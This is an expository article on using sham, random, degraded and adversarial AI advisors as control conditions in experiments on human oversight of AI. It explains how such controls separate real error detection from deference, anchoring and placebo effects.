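# Sham and placebo AI advisors as controls in human oversight experiments

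## How a control advisor separates error detection from deference

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it makes harm rarer or less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Usually the system proposes an answer, such as a diagnosis or a verdict on a news story, and a person, the overseer, accepts or replaces it. Studies of advice-taking and of debate between AI systems call the overseer the "judge".

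The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), reserves the word "effective" for human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The natural test is to score the final answers, but it is hard to tell from a good score whether the overseer helped, because the score can come from either error detection or deference. In error detection, the overseer rejects the system's answer more often when it is wrong than when it is right, because of something they noticed in the answer or in evidence they checked against it. In deference, the overseer adopts the answer regardless of whether it is right. If the system is usually right, deference also produces a good score, even though the overseer has added nothing.

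Overseers' reports of their own performance are not enough to separate error detection from deference. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects.

Experimenters can separate error detection from deference by replacing the real system with a control advisor and comparing how well overseers perform with each. The control advisor may give random or useless answers, make errors that the experimenters planted, or argue for the wrong side. Its role is similar to that of a placebo in a drug trial.

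### Two overseers with the same score

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 90 right. Overseer A accepts every answer, so A catches no errors and scores 90. Overseer B rejects 5 of the 10 wrong answers and, by mistake, 5 of the 90 right ones. Rejecting an answer means choosing the other option, so B gains five points and loses five. B therefore also scores 90, despite catching half of the model's errors.

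Two numbers describe the difference. Let *h* be the share of right advice that the overseer accepts, and *r* the share of wrong advice that the overseer rejects. For A, *h* is 1 and *r* is 0. For B, *h* is 85/90, or 0.94, and *r* is 0.5. If the advisor's own accuracy is *p*, then

accuracy = *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

The first term counts right answers accepted and the second counts wrong answers corrected. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write final accuracy as the same sum. (With more than two options the second term shrinks, because an overseer can reject a wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.)

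An overseer who always accepts has an accuracy of exactly *p*, which is the deference baseline. A and B are both at this baseline, so comparing final accuracy with the model's accuracy cannot distinguish them. Counting how often people follow the advice does not help much either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow.

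What separates A from B is discrimination:

*J* = *h* + *r* − 1

*J* is zero for anyone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, whether that person accepts all of it, none of it or a random half. It is one for perfect sorting. A has a *J* of 0 and B a *J* of 0.44. (Medical statisticians use the same quantity for diagnostic tests, under the name Youden's index.)

Accuracy can also improve while *J* stays at zero. The identity gives 74% accuracy for an overseer of the 90% model who accepts 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If a new interface feature, such as a fluent explanation beside each answer, makes the same person accept 95% of both, accuracy rises to 86%, but the overseer is no better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention may raise decision quality only by making people adhere to more recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate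 Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes such users as merely complying with the system. The paper reviews experiments on appropriate reliance, meaning reliance on advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. It kept 22 papers and excluded several others because they measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches towards its answer.

### An advisor that is right half the time

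Now give both overseers an advisor with *p* = 1/2. The identity becomes

accuracy = (*h* + *r*)/2 = (1 + *J*)/2

If A and B keep the same habits, A's score falls to 50%, which is chance, and B's to about 72%. Deference no longer raises the score, so the final score directly measures *J*. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the same advantage in consultancy, a design from debate research in which one AI argues to a judge for a side that is right half the time. Systematic deference then gives low accuracy, and the experiment has equal statistical power for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

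A good AI model makes a test less informative about the person using it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this effect for job tests on which candidates may use an AI. It defines an item's "AI floor" as the chance of passing with the best effortless strategy, such as submitting the AI's reply unread. This floor is closely related to the deference baseline. For equal precision (at the items' own level of difficulty), a test with floor *c* needs (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as many items as a test with no floor, which is three times as many at *c* = 0.5 and nineteen times as many at *c* = 0.9.

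The condition about habits matters, though, because Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on automation that performs badly. An overseer who notices that half the advice is bad will probably accept less of it, so *h* and *r* would describe behaviour towards a bad advisor rather than the real one. Recchia and colleagues raise a related worry about consultancy, in which the advisor is assigned a side. They say the case that matters in practice is an overseer who knows that the system is usually right and has seen its actual answer, which consultancy does not reproduce. Experimenters can reduce the problem by keeping the instructions and appearance of the real system and withholding feedback on each answer, but they cannot remove it entirely if the errors are obvious enough for people to notice the change.

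### What the overseer already knew

A positive *J* is not yet proof of error detection, because the overseer may know some of the answers already. Consider someone who ignores the advice completely and, working alone, is right on a share *q* of two-option questions. When the advice is right, this person's answer matches it with probability *q*, so *h* = *q*. When the advice is wrong, the person is right with probability *q* and so appears to reject it, which makes *r* = *q*. Hence

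*J* = 2*q* − 1

This is the own-knowledge floor, the score of a person who has not read the advice. At *q* = 0.72 it is 0.44, the same as B's score.

A subtler case is an overseer who knows 44% of the answers for certain, has no idea about the rest, and defers to the advisor whenever unsure. Working alone and guessing on the unknown questions, this person would get 72% right. With advice, *h* is 1, because someone following this rule never rejects right advice, and *r* is 0.44. The table compares the four overseers, with the last two labelled C and D.

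| Overseer | *h* | *r* | *J* | Accuracy, advisor right 90% of the time | Accuracy, advisor right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90% | 50% |
| B: rejects half the wrong answers and a few right ones | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 90% | 72% |
| C: ignores the advice, right 72% of the time alone | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 72% | 72% |
| D: answers when sure, defers otherwise | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 94% | 72% |

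*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets the baseline that a human-AI team must beat as the better of the human alone and the AI alone. D is a difficult case because D beats this baseline without ever noticing a flaw in what the model writes. D and the model together score 94%, against 90% for the model alone and 72% for D alone. Real overseers may well do the same. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of the success of an earlier experiment in sandwiching, where non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. The strategy works only as long as overseers know things that the model does not.

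An arm without advice, in which comparable people answer the same questions alone, deals with C and D. That arm measures *q*, and *J* has to exceed 2*q* − 1. This threshold is easiest to explain with an advisor that picks its option by coin flip. The bare recommendation holds no information about the truth, so no rule for combining it with one's own knowledge can raise accuracy above *q*, provided *q* is the best the person can do alone. Accuracy with this advisor is (1 + *J*)/2, so no such rule can raise *J* above 2*q* − 1. If *J* is higher, the overseer gained something more from the advisor's reasoning, from checking it, or from working harder because there was something to check. Because of the last possibility, people in the arm without advice need the same time and the same reference material.

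Overseers can also land below the floor. If A would have scored 72% alone, then accepting everything threw away knowledge that A had.

Some experimenters try to get the same information from one group by asking for an answer, showing the advice, then asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the usual scoring, which sorts trials by whether the first answer was right and whether the person kept it. All four categories require a first answer that differs from the advice. When the two agree, Guo and colleagues point out, the level of reliance is undefined because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may also anchor on their first answer. In addition, most real overseers see the AI's answer before forming their own. A separate arm without advice avoids both difficulties but requires more participants.

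### Why existing results are not enough

A reader may object that this doesn't require a fake advisor. Any study with known correct answers can measure *h* on the items the model got right and *r* on the items it got wrong.

A good model gives few wrong answers. In the example above, *r* is based on only ten, so catching one more error changes it by 0.1. More data would solve this problem, but it would not change the fact that a model's errors tend to fall on hard questions rather than on a random sample.

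Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people verify factual sentences written by an AI. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker had low confidence, people working without assistance were right 71.3% of the time where the fact-checker was right and 61.5% of the time where it was wrong. If these people had seen the fact-checker's verdicts, an analyst could have wrongly attributed all of the 38.5% of answers that were wrong in the second group to over-reliance. Jain and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting over-reliance only where assisted people do worse than unassisted people on the same items. The two accuracy rates also give a *J* of 0.33 (their sum minus 1), even though these people had no advice to judge.

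*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. It pooled ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, with more than 41,000 decisions and an AI that was right 77% of the time. Where one person disagreed with the AI, the study looked at how a second person had answered the same case, also without advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right, but went against it in only 47% of cases where it was wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing on a two-option question. The AI's wrong answers could not have misled anyone in the comparison, because nobody had seen them. The cases themselves were hard, or misleading to both people and the AI.

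An overseer can also get a high *J* by judging only how hard the questions look. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions look hard and the model's 10 errors all fall among them. Someone who rejects every answer to a hard-looking question, without reading any of the answers, rejects all 10 wrong ones and 10 right ones. That gives *r* = 1, *h* = 0.89 and a *J* of 0.89, twice B's. The final score is again 90. This rule has some practical value, but it would not catch errors on questions that look easy.

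Randomisation removes the problem. The experimenter prepares a right and a wrong answer for every question and randomly selects which one each overseer sees. Hard and easy questions then contribute equally to *h* and to *r*. The overseer who rejects on looks alone now rejects 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so *J* drops to zero. The own-knowledge floor is also simpler, because the same *q* applies to right and wrong answers. However, randomisation cannot guarantee that a wrong answer written for the experiment is as hard to spot as one the model would have produced by itself.

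### Sensitivity, response bias and automation bias

Signal detection theory, an older framework from psychology, covers much of this. It separates people's ability to detect a signal in noise from their readiness to report one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight with the error as the signal. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report one given the evidence they perceive. In these terms, *r* is the hit rate, 1 − *h* is the false-alarm rate, and *J* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Berger and colleagues reverse the labels, so that accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, but *J* is the same.

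The standard measure of sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The measure of bias is *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]. Under Berger and colleagues' labels, a negative *c* means a lean towards accepting advice. B has a *d*′ of about 1.6 and a *c* of about −0.8. *J* does not fully separate sensitivity from bias, since an overseer with B's sensitivity and no lean either way would have *h* and *r* of 0.79 and a *J* of 0.57. That overseer would score only 79% with the 90% model, so B's lean is sensible with that model. But *J* needs no assumption about normal curves, and it converts directly into accuracy with an advisor that is right half the time. Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction in terms of payoff, between what people lose by following the AI too much or too little and what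 they lose by following it on the wrong occasions.

Bias can shift while accuracy stands still. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The people who saw recommendations did become readier to declare a theme present, which changes the kind of error they make. (The signal here was the theme, not an error by the AI.)

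The best-known explanation for deference is automation bias, which Recchia and colleagues describe as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. A low *J* does not establish automation bias, because it does not show why people accepted the answers. For example, an overseer who would get 72% alone and knows that the model gets 90% has a good reason to defer. An *r* below the accuracy that similar people reach alone on the same questions is better evidence, because it means the advice has replaced correct answers that overseers would have given alone.

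People can also accept too little advice. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, when advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. That gives a *J* of 0.14, which means they were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a *c* of about 0.6, which is a clear lean towards rejection.

### The kinds of control advisor

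Each kind of control advisor rules out a different alternative to the explanation that overseers catch errors. A random advisor, whose recommendations depend on chance, rules out the explanation that the overseer's score only reflects the advisor's accuracy. A sham advisor looks and behaves like the real system but gives no useful help. It rules out the placebo effect of AI, a change in performance or expectations that comes from believing an AI is helping. A degraded advisor, which experimenters make less accurate on purpose by planting errors or lowering its reliability, rules out the possibility that overseers looked competent because there were almost no errors to catch. Experimenters instruct an adversarial advisor to argue for a wrong answer, which rules out the explanation that overseers catch careless errors but would accept a wrong answer that is well argued.

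The four kinds of control advisor overlap in practice. A consultant assigned a side at random is like a random advisor in that its choice of side gives no information about the right answer, but half the time it also argues deliberately for something false. None of the four replaces the arm without advice, because an overseer who knows the subject can do well against all of them without learning anything from what the advisor wrote.

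## Judge-advisor experiments with random advice

Psychologists have a standard method for measuring how far advice moves someone's judgement, and a few have used it with advice they told participants was worthless. The advice is usually a single number without an argument, so these experiments show how far people move towards an answer merely because they have seen it.

### The judge-advisor method

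Sniezek and Buckley introduced the method in 1995 as the "judge-advisor system". According to Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), they thought research on groups of equals had missed a common situation, in which one person takes advice but decides alone. The judge gives a first estimate, sees the advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one.

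Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) describe a typical version in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. In their first experiment, 27 students answered 60 questions about the air distance between two European capitals. For each question, the student gave an estimate and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7, saw the advisor's estimate, and then gave a second estimate and confidence rating. The students believed that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 earlier participants, but the program generated the advice by raising or lowering the student's own first estimate by between 5% and 75%. The advisor was a sham because its estimates added no information about the true distance to what the student had already supplied.

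The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge first estimates the distance from Madrid to Rome at 1,000 km, sees advice of 1,400 km and settles on 1,120 km. The judge has moved 120 of the 400 km toward the advice, so the weight is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge keeps the first estimate and 1 if the judge adopts the advice.

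The best weight for advice depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are. If their errors are independent and average zero, with variance *s*² for the judge and *t*² for the advisor, the most accurate weighted average of their estimates gives the advice a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²). This is one half when the two are equally accurate. Judges usually give advice less weight than this, a tendency that Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called egocentric discounting. Treffenstädt, citing a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, counts it among the most robust findings in the field.

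Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their initial estimate towards the advice. They moved 48% of the way when the advisor's description suggested good advice, 37% when the description was neutral, and 32% when it suggested poor advice. The effect of the advice's actual accuracy is less certain, because Bailey and colleagues could code it for only 35% of the results.

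Giving a poor advisor a weight of 0.32 may be reasonable, since even a novice's estimate contains some information, but the right weight for a random number is zero.

### Advice that people knew was useless

In *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (the overuse of invalid advice), Schultze (2010) told some participants that their advice consisted of random numbers from a computer and had no validity. These participants still gave the advice some weight, though much less than participants gave to advisors they believed to be competent.

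Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, followed this up with four experiments. Bailey and colleagues list the samples as 28, 30, 99 and 92 students in Germany, who estimated distances and could earn a reward for accuracy, which gave them a reason to ignore bad advice. The experimenters introduced the advice as useless, but the students still systematically moved towards it. The meta-analysis gives average weights between 0.21 and 0.24 for the four experiments. These averages include conditions with advice of different quality, so the weight of the useless advice alone may have been lower. The 2015 sham advisor, supposedly 7th out of 100, had an average weight of 0.24 on the same kind of question.

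Schultze and colleagues attribute the movement to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number that people have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune and then estimate what percentage of United Nations countries are African. *Anchoring and Adjustment* reports a median estimate of 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10.

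Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. In an older account, people start from the anchor and adjust away from it but stop too early. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence of such one-directional adjustment in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. Schultze's dissertation favours a different account, in which asking whether the anchor might be right leads people to recall mostly facts that fit it. Someone who wonders whether two cities could be 2,500 km apart may think of the long flight and the different climate, and still have these in mind when making the final estimate.

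An alternative explanation is that participants used the advice on purpose, perhaps because they did not quite believe it was useless. The dissertation found that this explained part of the movement toward the advice, since people did misjudge the validity of the random numbers. In the 2017 experiments, however, the movement remained after Schultze and colleagues controlled for intentional use of the advice. They also found that the part due to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice.

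Other experiments suggest that disbelief does not explain the whole effect. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals chose sentences closer to a sentencing demand even when they had produced that demand themselves by throwing dice. They had little reason to suspect that their own throw reflected expertise.

Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. Across four experiments, people gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still moved their final answers. The more weight people gave to advice, the more their confidence changed, but there was no such relation for anchors. This suggests that people moved towards the anchors without regarding them as informative. The number affected answers only if it concerned the item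 being judged.

People who know that information is bad may also try to correct for it instead of ignoring it. In *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking*, Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter asked 159 people to estimate the cost of building a house from valid and invalid price quotations. The participants tried to take in the invalid quotations and correct for them later. This is harder than ignoring them, because people have to know how far the invalid quotations have moved their estimates.

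Experiments in which participants are told that the advice is useless have an advantage over most experiments on anchoring to AI, because the participants have no good reason to follow the advice. Moving towards an informative number is often sensible. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins gives the example of pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. In a later essay, *The AI behind the curtain* (2026), he criticises an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which participants were told an AI was 85% accurate and then shown predictions that were right only 58.3% of the time. Participants who followed those predictions were acting on what the experimenters had told them, so it is misleading to call their behaviour an anchoring bias.

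It is less clear what happens when people have to discover for themselves that an advisor is no good. In an experiment described on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisors who performed above, at or below chance. Even after many encounters with each advisor, they followed the advice more than the advisor's record justified. The researchers attributed this to optimistic initial expectations and later confirmation bias. An overseer who isn't warned that an AI advisor is random might therefore take a long time to notice.

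### What a positive weight can mean

A judge who changes an estimate from 1,000 km to 1,120 km after seeing advice of 1,400 km may have learned something from the advice, anchored on it, or moved toward it out of politeness. Treffenstädt cites Harvey and Fischer's (1997) suggestion that judges give advice a token weight because an advisor who is ignored may stop offering it. The change may also have had nothing to do with the advice, because people who answer a hard question twice often give two different answers.

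Random advice removes learning, provided people already know roughly how large the answers should be. (If they don't, they can learn something about the scale of European distances from a random number between 500 and 4,000 km.) But random advice alone does not remove the effect of answering twice. Suppose a judge first estimates 3,000 km and would lower that to 2,900 km on reflection, with or without advice. A random number between 500 and 4,000 km will usually be lower than the first estimate. If it is 2,250 km, the average of that range, the formula gives a weight of 100/750, or 0.13, even if the judge never looked at the advice.

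The remedy is to add a group that makes a second estimate without seeing advice. For each question, the experimenter draws a random number exactly as in the advice group, keeps it hidden, and calculates its weight as if participants had seen it. Any weight in this group must come from second thoughts, noise or the formula itself. The table shows which influences can affect the weight in each group.

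| Reason for moving | Genuine advice | Number that people know is random | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the advice | yes | no | no |
| Politeness towards an advisor | yes | no | no |
| Anchoring | yes | yes | no |
| Second thoughts and noise | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the average weights in the three groups were 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Second thoughts and noise would account for 0.05, anchoring for another 0.10, and learning and politeness together for the remaining 0.25. This subtraction is valid only if good advice anchors people as strongly as random advice does, as Schultze and colleagues found in 2017.

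To separate politeness from learning, experiments must also compare the same advice from a person and from a computer. Hütter and Fiedler did this and found no difference. Politeness probably matters little in most of these experiments anyway, because the advisor is seldom present and often does not exist. Participants might still use the advice to please the experimenter, and making the advice random does not rule that out.

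People in the hidden-number group should also expect advice when they make their first estimate. Rebholz and Hütter (2022) found that people gave less weight to unexpected advice than to expected advice, at least when the same people received both kinds. If people treat their first estimate as provisional because they expect advice, they will revise it more, whatever the advice is.

### Advice close to the first estimate

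The weight of advice is a ratio that is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. When the two are close, the ratio is unstable because small changes in the judge's estimate produce large weights. For example, suppose a judge ignores the advice but gives a second estimate that is randomly 30 km higher or lower than the first. The weight is 0.075 or −0.075 if the advice is 400 km from the first estimate, and 0.6 or −0.6 if it is 50 km away.

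These errors would cancel out over many questions, but researchers usually set negative weights to zero and weights above one to one. The weights of 0.6 and −0.6 then become 0.6 and 0, and a judge who ignored the advice appears to have given it an average weight of 0.3. Bailey and colleagues note that this practice biases results towards finding that people take advice. The bias is small in ordinary experiments, where fewer than 5% of weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is more serious with useless advice, because the question is whether the true weight is zero, and if it is, half of the errors are negative. The hidden-number group is useful here too, since the same practice inflates its weights.

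Another solution does not require first estimates. If the experimenter assigns random numbers to people, those who see high numbers and those who see low ones should have the same opinions on average beforehand. Dividing the difference between the two groups' final answers by the difference between the numbers they saw then estimates the weight they gave the numbers. Second thoughts affect both groups equally, so they cancel out. For the wheel of fortune, this gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36, close to the average weight of real advice in the meta-analysis. The comparison is rough because the wheel figures are medians and the tasks are different.

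Close advice also affects people's confidence, which the ratio does not measure. In the 2015 experiment, when the advice was nearest to their first estimate, students kept that estimate in about 80% of cases but became more confident in it. The program had built the advice from their own answer, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An overseer who makes a mistake and then sees an AI make the same mistake could also become more confident, and the measured weight would still be zero.

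### From numbers to reasoning

Researchers now also use the method with AI advisors. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the size of the shift as a behavioural measure of trust. It is fair to call this trust, but neither an average weight nor a count of how often people follow advice shows whether they trusted the right answers.

Suppose two judges receive accurate advice on half of the questions and inaccurate advice on the other half. The first moves 40% of the way towards every piece of advice. The second moves 80% of the way towards the accurate advice and ignores the rest. Both give the advice an average weight of 0.4. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to calculate the average weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice, then subtract the second from the first. This difference, the numerical counterpart of *J*, is 0 for the first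 judge and 0.8 for the second.

Even a large difference would not show that the second judge had found anything wrong with the bad advice, because a judge can only assess a bare number by comparing it with what they already believe. Yaniv (2004) found that people gave the least weight to the most distant advice. The 2015 experiments confirmed that weight declines slowly at larger distances, although it was also low for very close advice. Bad advice will usually be further than good advice from a well-informed judge's estimate, so such a judge will discount it more, which is a numerical form of the own-knowledge floor.

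The lack of reasons may also help explain why people discount advice at all. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, set out the argument that judges know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's, so it is largely rational for them to discount unsupported advice. They also cite evidence against it from Soll and Mannes, who found that people discounted advice just as much when they could no longer see the cues behind their own first estimate. If the argument is right, an AI that explains its answer should have more influence than one that only gives an answer, whether or not the explanation is sound.

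What does carry over from these experiments is that anchoring can hide error detection. Suppose an overseer would get a share *q* of two-option questions right alone, but on a share *k* of them, chosen without regard to what the overseer knows, simply adopts the AI's verdict. Then *h* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*q* and *r* = (1 − *k*)*q*, so

*J* = (1 − *k*)(2*q* − 1)

With *q* at 0.72 and *k* at 0.2, *J* falls from 0.44 to 0.35. An overseer who makes up this loss by finding real flaws in the AI's reasoning ends up exactly at the own-knowledge floor and looks like someone who found none. The loss is smaller if people adopt the verdict mainly when they would otherwise have guessed, because they give up little knowledge. An experimenter can measure the loss by showing one group the AI's verdicts without the reasoning. If overseers who also see the reasoning do better than that group, the gain comes from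 the reasoning.

Experimenters also cannot assume that people will examine an advisor's reasons when it gives them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice moved people's moral judgements whether or not it came with a justification. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment could not measure how well people detect errors. Measuring that requires a task with known answers and an advisor whose work people can check, such as the analysis agent in a later experiment, whose preferences the researchers set by coin flip.

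## Experiments that change only what people believe about the AI

People's answers can shift toward a number even when they know the number is useless. Some experimenters in human-computer interaction research give people no number at all. They tell people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI, and measure whether people's performance improves. Others give everyone the same recommendation and change only who supposedly made it.

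### Why the control group must expect help

In medicine, a placebo is a sham treatment such as a sugar pill, and the placebo effect is the improvement that comes from expecting it to work. In the nocebo effect, people do worse because they expect to. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of studying this with technology. A placebo study compares a sham system with no system, to test whether expectations have an effect. A placebo-controlled study compares a working system with a sham, to test whether the system does more than expectations alone.

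A placebo-controlled study is valid only if people expect as much from the sham as from the working system. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot, Simons and colleagues, 2013) makes this argument about psychological treatments and training. Many researchers give the control group another activity, known as an active control. Boot and colleagues accept that this is better than giving the group no activity, but point out that people may not expect the other activity to help. In a University of Illinois news release, Simons says the benefits of brain-training games for the elderly might come only from expectations.

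Suppose overseers get 72% of answers right alone and 80% with an AI assistant. If believing in the assistant is enough to raise their score to 75%, perhaps because they concentrate harder, then the assistant itself contributes only five points of the eight-point gain. A convincing sham would reveal this. A sham they only half believed might raise the score to just 73%, and the assistant would then appear to contribute seven points.

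Boot and colleagues recommend measuring expectations. Experimenters can ask both groups beforehand how well they expect to do on the outcome the experiment will measure, since someone may expect an AI to make them faster but not more accurate. Asking again afterwards also makes sense, because people may lose faith in a sham while using it. This risk is greater when the sham gives recommendations, as in some medical trials, because people can see that the recommendations are bad.

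### An AI that did nothing for word puzzles

In their first experiment, Kosch and colleagues asked people online to unscramble 20 English words, with 45 seconds for each. They recruited 369 people and analysed 255, excluding 114, most of whom had failed questions about the instructions. They told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty of the puzzles, and another that the difficulty would depend on their errors. They told the third group that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through their webcam, work out how stressed they were, and choose puzzles accordingly. In fact, all three groups got the same puzzles in random order.

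The groups solved 70.6%, 71.1% and 67.6% of the puzzles respectively, and neither sham group differed significantly from the control group. However, only the error-based description significantly raised people's expectations of their own performance, so the experiment was a poor test of the webcam description.

People in the error-based group could have discovered the deception by checking whether a mistake led to an easier puzzle. Afterwards they still rated the puzzles as better adapted than the control group did, 4.3 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Kosch and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as an explanation, since an easy puzzle will sometimes follow a mistake by chance, and this may impress people more than the times it doesn't. The result is discouraging for human oversight, which requires people to notice when a system is not working as described.

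The second experiment compared the webcam AI with no AI in the same people, 75 of whom remained in the analysis. Each person attempted 40 puzzles under each description, in an order that varied between people. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. They actually solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, or about 24 of the 40 in both cases. Their estimate for the sham AI was therefore about right, but they underestimated how well they would do without it. After finishing, they still rated their performance with the AI as better, and Kosch and colleagues call this lasting belief the placebo effect.

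People who expected more benefit from the AI also improved more with it, with a correlation of 0.28. Kosch and colleagues take this as partial evidence that expectations affect performance. But the description raised expectations by three puzzles on average while the average score did not change, which is hard to explain if expectations were driving the scores. Practice might account for the correlation, because someone who started using the AI after 40 ordinary puzzles could have both expected and achieved a better result.

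### A sham AI for recognising letters

*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did report an effect on performance, in a much simpler laboratory task. One of two letters, such as E or F, appeared for 50 milliseconds before a scribble covered it, and the participant pressed a key to say which it had been. Each person did this 400 times, half of them with an AI supposedly active. Electrodes on the fingers supposedly let the AI measure the person's stress and adjust the pace to it. In reality the pace was random throughout.

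Kloft and colleagues also tried to produce a nocebo effect. They told 31 of the 64 people in the analysis that the system was "cutting-edge" and reliable, and that earlier users had performed better and felt less stressed with it. They told the other 33 that the system was unreliable and risky, and that earlier users had performed worse and felt more stressed.

Both groups expected the AI to help. Across estimates made before and after the task, participants estimated that they would get 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The measured differences were far smaller. People responded in an average of 604 milliseconds with the sham AI on and 611 with it off, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. They were right 90.1% of the time with it on and 89.4% with it off. Practice had a larger effect, since people were 23 milliseconds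 faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

To explain the improvement, Kloft and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for quick choices between two options. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for E and F until the total for one letter reaches a threshold. The drift rate *v* is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct letter. The boundary separation *a* is the distance between the two thresholds. It is larger for cautious people, who want more evidence before answering. The non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the letter and moving a finger.

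In the simplest version of the model,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*av*))

average decision time = (*a* / 2*v*) · tanh(*av* / 2)

With an evidence-gathering rate of *v* = 2 and a caution level of *a* = 1.45, both close to the fitted values, accuracy is 94.8% and a decision takes 325 milliseconds. A person who becomes 6% more cautious reaches 95.6% accuracy but takes 26 milliseconds longer. A person who gathers evidence 6% faster also reaches 95.6% and saves 13 milliseconds. Gathering evidence faster can therefore make someone both faster and more accurate, which extra caution cannot do.

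The fitted coefficients imply that people gathered evidence about 6% faster when they thought the AI was on. They were also slightly more cautious and had a slightly shorter non-decision time. They got more out of the same brief glimpse of a letter, as someone paying closer attention might. Kloft and colleagues suggest that greater confidence could be the reason.

But the evidence for any effect on performance is weaker than it appears. The analysis of about 22,500 responses allowed some people to be faster than others overall, but it assumed that the sham AI changed everyone's speed by the same amount. If people differ in how they react to a sham AI, the estimate looks more precise than it is. An ordinary test on the averages of the 58 people in this analysis would give *t* = 0.12 × √58, or about 0.9, and significance requires about 2. The drift-diffusion model makes a similar assumption.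 The headline of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's news report, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, is too strong for this evidence.

The improvement may also have had a cause other than belief in the AI's help. When Kloft and colleagues revealed the deception, 27 people said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 had been partly suspicious and 10 had not believed in it. The effect did not depend on how much people said they had believed. They may have misreported their earlier beliefs once they knew the truth. Alternatively, some participants may have tried harder because they felt watched, since the instructions for the active condition said that the AI would monitor their behaviour and stress.

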